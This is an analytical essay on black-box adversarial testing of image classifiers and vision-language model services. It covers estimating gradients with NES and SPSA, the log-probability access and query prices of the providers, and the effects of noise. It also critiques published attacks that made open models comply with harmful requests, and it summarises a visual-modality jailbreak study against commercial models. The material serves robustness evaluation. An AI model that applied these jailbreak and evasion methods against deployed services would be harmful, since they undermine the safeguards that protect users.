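The researchers wanted the service to label a photograph of skiers "dog". For the original photograph, it returned labels such as "skiing" but no score for "dog". An attack that measured the loss at two nearby images would almost certainly have received no "dog" score for either. They solved this by starting from a different picture:

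1. Start with a photograph of a dog, for which the service does return a "dog" score.
2. Estimate the gradient of that score with NES, and change the image to raise it.
3. Move every colour value closer to the skiing photograph, but only as far as "dog" stays on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every value is within the budget of the skiing photograph.

The finished image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. It still listed "snow" at 84%. The perturbation limit was 0.1, or about 25 colour levels, roughly three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Only step 2 uses a gradient estimate, so SPSA could replace NES there. The published result is a single example, with no success rate or query count for the Google service.

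Ilyas and colleagues did measure the price of missing information on Inception v3, a network they ran themselves. The attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class with a budget of 0.05:

| What the attack could see | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of every class | 99.2% | 11,650 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.7% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.8 million |

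For the last row, they had to build a score from labels. They made 50 copies of the image with random noise added to each, and counted how often the target class was the top label. If the target is "dog", an image that keeps that label under most of the noise is further inside the "dog" region than one that rarely does, so the count rises as the attack progresses. Each measurement takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for most of the increase over the middle row (50 × 49,624 is about 2.5 million).

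In this test, the attack needed about 240 times as many queries once the probabilities were removed from the output. A provider that removes them hinders real attackers who rely on such a search. It also lowers the risk measured with the attack but leaves every adversarial example in place, which Uesato and colleagues call obscurity.

### What language-model services return in late 2026

For a language model, the natural score is a log probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token. OpenAI and Google have returned log probabilities for older models but don't return them for their most capable new ones.

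OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they have turned the model's reasoning off. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This implies that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return log probabilities, although OpenAI doesn't say so outright. A tester who uses those log probabilities is testing the model without its reasoning, so the result may not hold for customers who leave reasoning on.

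Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log probabilities among the settings this interface ignores. The interface ignores most unsupported settings silently, so a test script that requests log probabilities could run without an error and receive none.

Google announced log probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*) but later withdrew them. A December 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still describes them, but by July 2026 that section had gone from the page. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug. The reply was that Gemini 3.x models intentionally no longer return log probabilities.

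Even a service that returns log probabilities may not return the ones a tester needs. Many attacks on language models require the probability of a whole text that the tester has chosen. Google's feature covered only the most probable tokens at each step of the model's own answer. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, accepted requests for the top 20, as a developer shows in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*

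Suppose the chosen text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the loss is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2. A tester who runs the model locally can feed in the text and read all three probabilities. A tester who uses the service might see the 0.2 in the service's list of likely tokens for the first step. But if the model then starts its answer with a different token, the later lists are for the continuation of that answer, and the 0.5 and 0.4 never appear. If the first token isn't probable enough to make the list, the tester doesn't see the 0.2 either.

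Questions with one-word answers avoid this problem. Suppose a company asks a vision-language model whether a picture breaks its rules, and the model must answer "yes" or "no". If the log probabilities of the two answers are −0.2 and −1.8, the difference is 1.6, which is the margin loss again. SPSA can use that number as it would use an image classifier's scores. So the first premise can hold for a language model that acts as a classifier, if the service returns log probabilities, but it mostly fails for one that writes free text.

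### Whether the system stays the same

An SPSA run compares thousands of measurements, and a commercial model can change during the run. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations. OpenAI also offers the model name chat-latest, which always points to the current ChatGPT model. It replaced the model behind that name in June, August and October.

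Such a change directly distorts few gradient estimates, because few pairs of measurements have one taken before it and one after. The larger problem is that the attack's earlier steps moved the image towards a failure of the old model. A tester can guard against this by using a fixed version where one exists, measuring an unchanged reference image at regular intervals, and rechecking every failure at the end of the run.

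The loss can also become unavailable. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers report that their requests for log probabilities worked one day and returned an error the next.

A filter can also disrupt SPSA by blocking one of the two images in a pair, which leaves the tester with no difference to work with. OpenAI warns users of its GPT-5.6 models that automatic classifiers may block some requests about cybersecurity or biology, including legitimate ones. A realistic test has to include both the model and the filter, because the public uses the two together. But a comparison of the models themselves should leave the filter out, because a strict filter can make a weak model look robust.

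### What random answers cost

Language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. But Google Cloud warns that a small amount of variation remains at a temperature of zero, and that fixing the seed of the random number generator doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Anthropic's compatibility interface ignores the seed, and OpenAI doesn't let developers set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra.

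SPSA tolerates this kind of noise because Spall designed it for noisy measurements. The price is more queries, and a simple formula gives the approximate amount. Let S be the typical difference between the two measurements in a pair when there is no noise, and N the typical error that noise adds to that difference. To estimate the gradient as accurately as before, the tester has to multiply the number of queries by about

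1 + (N/S)²

The formula holds for inputs with many variables. Even without noise, a single SPSA estimate contains interference from all the other variables, proportional in size to S. The noise is independent of this interference, so the squares of the two errors add, and averaging over more pairs reduces both. Noise a tenth as large as the signal therefore raises the number of queries by only 1%, noise as large as the signal doubles it, and noise ten times as large multiplies it by about 100.

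The noise is especially severe when the service returns only text. Suppose a model answers "yes" 50% of the time for one image in a pair and 51% of the time for the other, so the signal S is 0.01. Each answer counts as 0 or 1, so the difference between two single answers has a typical error of about 0.71. That is about 71 times the signal, and the tester needs about 5,000 times as many queries as with exact probabilities.

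Rare failures are harder still to find. If the model fails on one answer in 10,000, only about one pair of answers in 5,000 contains a failure, and the other pairs give the search no direction.

In an early experiment, reported in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) needed a mean of 24,780 queries to make Inception v3 choose a particular wrong class. Finding images that still worked after a random rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction took a mean of 3.78 million queries, about 150 times as many. The second test also allowed twice the budget, used only ten images and ran until more than 90% of 100 sampled rotations succeeded, so the ratio isn't a general estimate of how many more queries noise requires.

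Randomness in a model's scores makes SPSA a less fair test. If two models have the same adversarial examples but one gives noisier scores, the same number of queries will tend to find fewer failures in the noisier one. A tester can estimate N by sending the same image many times, and S by measuring pairs in random directions and subtracting the noise's contribution. The formula then gives the number of queries that would make the comparison fairer.

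### The price of a run

OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna and $2 for GPT-6 Sol when it released them in September 2026. If an image and a short question together take 1,000 tokens, a thousand queries cost $0.10 with Luna and $2 with Sol. One-token answers add 0.5% to either figure.

| Run on one image | Queries | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for Ilyas and colleagues with every probability | 11,650 | $1.17 | $23 |
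| 50,000 steps with one pair each | 100,000 | $10 | $200 |
| Uesato and colleagues' settings, all 100 steps | 819,200 | $82 | $1,638 |
| The same, with ten times the queries because of noise | 8,192,000 | $819 | $16,384 |

Queries have become much cheaper. Ilyas and colleagues cited a commercial detector of indecent images that cost at least $2,400 per million queries in 2018. A million queries would cost $100 at the Luna price used here.

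These prices favour an attacker over a tester. An attacker may need only one image that works, and can pick an easy one. A tester who wants to report robust accuracy has to attack a whole sample, including the images that withstand the attack and so use the full 819,200 queries. If all 1,000 images in a sample used that many, the test would cost about $82,000 with Luna and $1.6 million with Sol, though many images would need far fewer.

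Time can be a tighter limit than money. At ten queries per second, 819,200 queries take about 23 hours. SPSA can save time by sending thousands of queries at once, but OpenAI can return an error when a customer's traffic rises too quickly, so the tester may have to spread the queries out. Requests for scores can also have a separate limit. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reports reaching Google's daily limit on requests for log probabilities after three calls.

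### Testers with extra access

A developer can remove most of these obstacles for a trusted tester without handing over the weights. It can return the probability of any text the tester chooses, keep one version of the model running, reduce the randomness and lift the limits on traffic. SPSA is most useful to a tester in this position, who can calculate a loss but not a gradient. A tester who also receives the weights should start with PGD and use SPSA to check for gradient masking.

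The search is no longer realistic, since the public doesn't have these privileges, but the failures it finds may still be realistic. Anyone who has an image the tester found can send it to the public service. Some failures in the private setup will not survive rounding or a filter, so before reporting an image, the tester should submit it through the ordinary upload with the filters switched on.

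Extra access also makes a negative result more informative. If a tester with only public access finds nothing, the attack may have failed only because the tester couldn't see the model's scores, and an attacker who uses a different method may still succeed. Comparing companies fairly requires giving every tester the same access to every model. Otherwise the developer that grants the most access will tend to have the worst results.

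OpenAI has two special access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, that let approved security specialists use its models to find and reproduce flaws in systems they have permission to test. OpenAI mentions no additional scores in its announcement, so the programme doesn't appear to provide the scores needed for an SPSA test of the models themselves.

### Three vision-language models as a hard case

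For an image classifier, the fourth premise holds almost by definition, because the margin loss drops below zero exactly when the model makes a mistake. A chat model's failure might instead be answering a request it should have refused. The tester then needs a number that changes steadily as the model gets closer to giving such an answer, and the obvious candidates are imperfect. For example, OpenAI has offered moderation scores for its models' answers since June 2026. But if the model refuses for both images in a pair, both refusals are likely to get nearly the same low score, which gives the search almost no gradient to follow.

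In their January 2026 attack, Guan and colleagues searched for an image that made a model more likely to produce a small set of harmful texts. They then checked whether the same image made the model comply with other harmful requests. Their loss was based on the probability of the chosen texts, so it was only a stand-in for the failure they measured.

The attack was tested on InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, three open models from 2023, running on the researchers' own hardware. The researchers call it black-box because it uses no gradients, but it needs the model's probabilities for whole texts chosen by the attacker, which the main commercial services don't provide. The changes of 0.0001 that it makes to the image to take its measurements would also mostly vanish when a service rounded the uploaded image. The experiment is closer to a test by someone with privileged access than to an attack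 by an outsider.

With no limit on the change to the image, the attack succeeded on 83% of 100 test requests for InstructBLIP, 73% for LLaVA and 60% for MiniGPT-4, judged by hand. Guan and colleagues give no success rates for the unchanged image in this evaluation, so we can't tell how much the attack raised them.

A second evaluation does include the unchanged image. It uses 40 requests in four categories, with GPT-4o as the judge. For InstructBLIP, success in one category rose from 5% to 80%. It is unclear how successes were counted, because the main text describes an average over ten answers to each request, while the appendix counts a success if at least one of the ten is harmful. A model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time would score 10% under the first rule and about 65% under the second.

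The third evaluation used 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. The table gives the share of answers that an automatic classifier rated as toxic in at least one of six ways. The figures in brackets are for an earlier white-box attack by Qi and colleagues, which uses the exact gradient.

| Model | Unchanged image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
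| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 55.5% (61.3%) | 56.0% (60.2%) | 57.1% (59.9%) | 64.0% (55.7%) |
| LLaVA | 9.2% | 61.4% (30.3%) | 61.3% (52.3%) | 60.9% (51.5%) | 60.1% (50.6%) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 47.4% (53.6%) | 47.2% (59.4%) | 47.2% (67.2%) | 54.1% (66.0%) |

When the change is limited, the white-box attack does better than SPSA on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, but SPSA has the higher figure on LLaVA at every budget. The LLaVA result contradicts Guan and colleagues' statement that the white-box attack does better whenever there is a limit. In the GPT-4o evaluation of MiniGPT-4, SPSA was weaker than the white-box attack in all four categories at 32/255. At 64/255, it was about 15 percentage points stronger in two categories and slightly weaker in the other two.

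The LLaVA row is odd because raising the budget from 16/255 to 64/255 made no difference, and images made on the other two models worked as well on LLaVA as images made on LLaVA itself, with toxicity rates of up to 61.5% and 61.6%. Perhaps the attack had already produced as much toxicity as it could, or perhaps almost any sufficiently altered image has this effect on LLaVA, in which case SPSA's gradient estimates contributed little.

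The results over time raise the same doubt. The loss moved up and down within a range instead of falling steadily, and so did toxicity when the researchers varied the number of steps:

| Steps | Gaussian perturbations | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39.7% | 42.2% |
| 10,000 | 54.0% | 36.9% |
| 20,000 | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| 30,000 | 36.0% | 49.7% |
| 40,000 | 47.2% | 35.2% |

The 10,000-step result with Gaussian perturbations almost exactly matches MiniGPT-4's result with no limit, including the rates for the separate kinds of toxicity. The step experiment therefore probably used MiniGPT-4, whose rate with an unchanged image was 34.8%. If so, several of the longer runs ended barely above that rate, and the main MiniGPT-4 result may come from the best of several stopping points. Picking the best image is legitimate when the aim is to find a failure, but it gives SPSA an advantage in a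 comparison with an attack judged only on its final image.

Guan and colleagues conclude that an attack can succeed without converging. The model failures they report are real whatever caused them, but two missing baselines make it hard to attribute those failures to SPSA. The first is an image with random noise of the same size. The attack takes one pair of measurements per step and moves every colour value by a fixed amount, so each step is close to random for an image with 150,528 values. If the step size of 1 means one colour level, 50,000 random steps would typically move a value by more than 200 levels if nothing limited the change. An unlimited attack could therefore end with something close to noise even if its gradient estimates contained no information. The second baseline is a random search that keeps a change only when the loss falls, which would show whether estimating a gradient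 was worth the queries.

SPSA needed 50,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for the white-box attack. Elsewhere, the researchers give 50,000 as the number of passes through the model, which would allow only 25,000 steps because each step takes two measurements. They also give two running times for SPSA on MiniGPT-4, 5 hours in the text and 55 hours in the table. The longer time is more plausible, because the white-box attack took 9 hours on that model, and SPSA was much slower than the white-box attack on both LLaVA (48 hours against 6) and InstructBLIP (22 hours against 3).

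SPSA used 16 gigabytes of memory on MiniGPT-4, half as much as the white-box attack, because it doesn't calculate gradients. That could help a tester who has a model's weights but a graphics card with little memory, though it doesn't help an outsider, who doesn't run the model.

### Tests that need no scores

Newer tests of deployed vision-language models use only the models' answers. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their attacks convey a prohibited request through what a picture shows, rather than through tiny changes to its pixels. One attack succeeded on 40.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text version.

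This test is realistic, since it uses only the inputs and outputs that a customer has. The text version makes the comparison between images and text fairly even, because Azulay and colleagues kept the rest of the procedure the same. Both versions got five attempts at each request and needed only one success. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations. One judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which therefore helped judge its own answers, although the other two could outvote it.

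The attacks have no perturbation budget, and they target a different kind of failure than SPSA does. A model could withstand every small change to an image's pixels and still comply with a request that the picture conveys. Zhang, Jia and their colleagues' transfer attacks on commercial models are closer to SPSA's purpose because they use small changes to pixels. They are also realistic for an outsider, who can make the images on public models and needs only the service's ordinary answers to check them.
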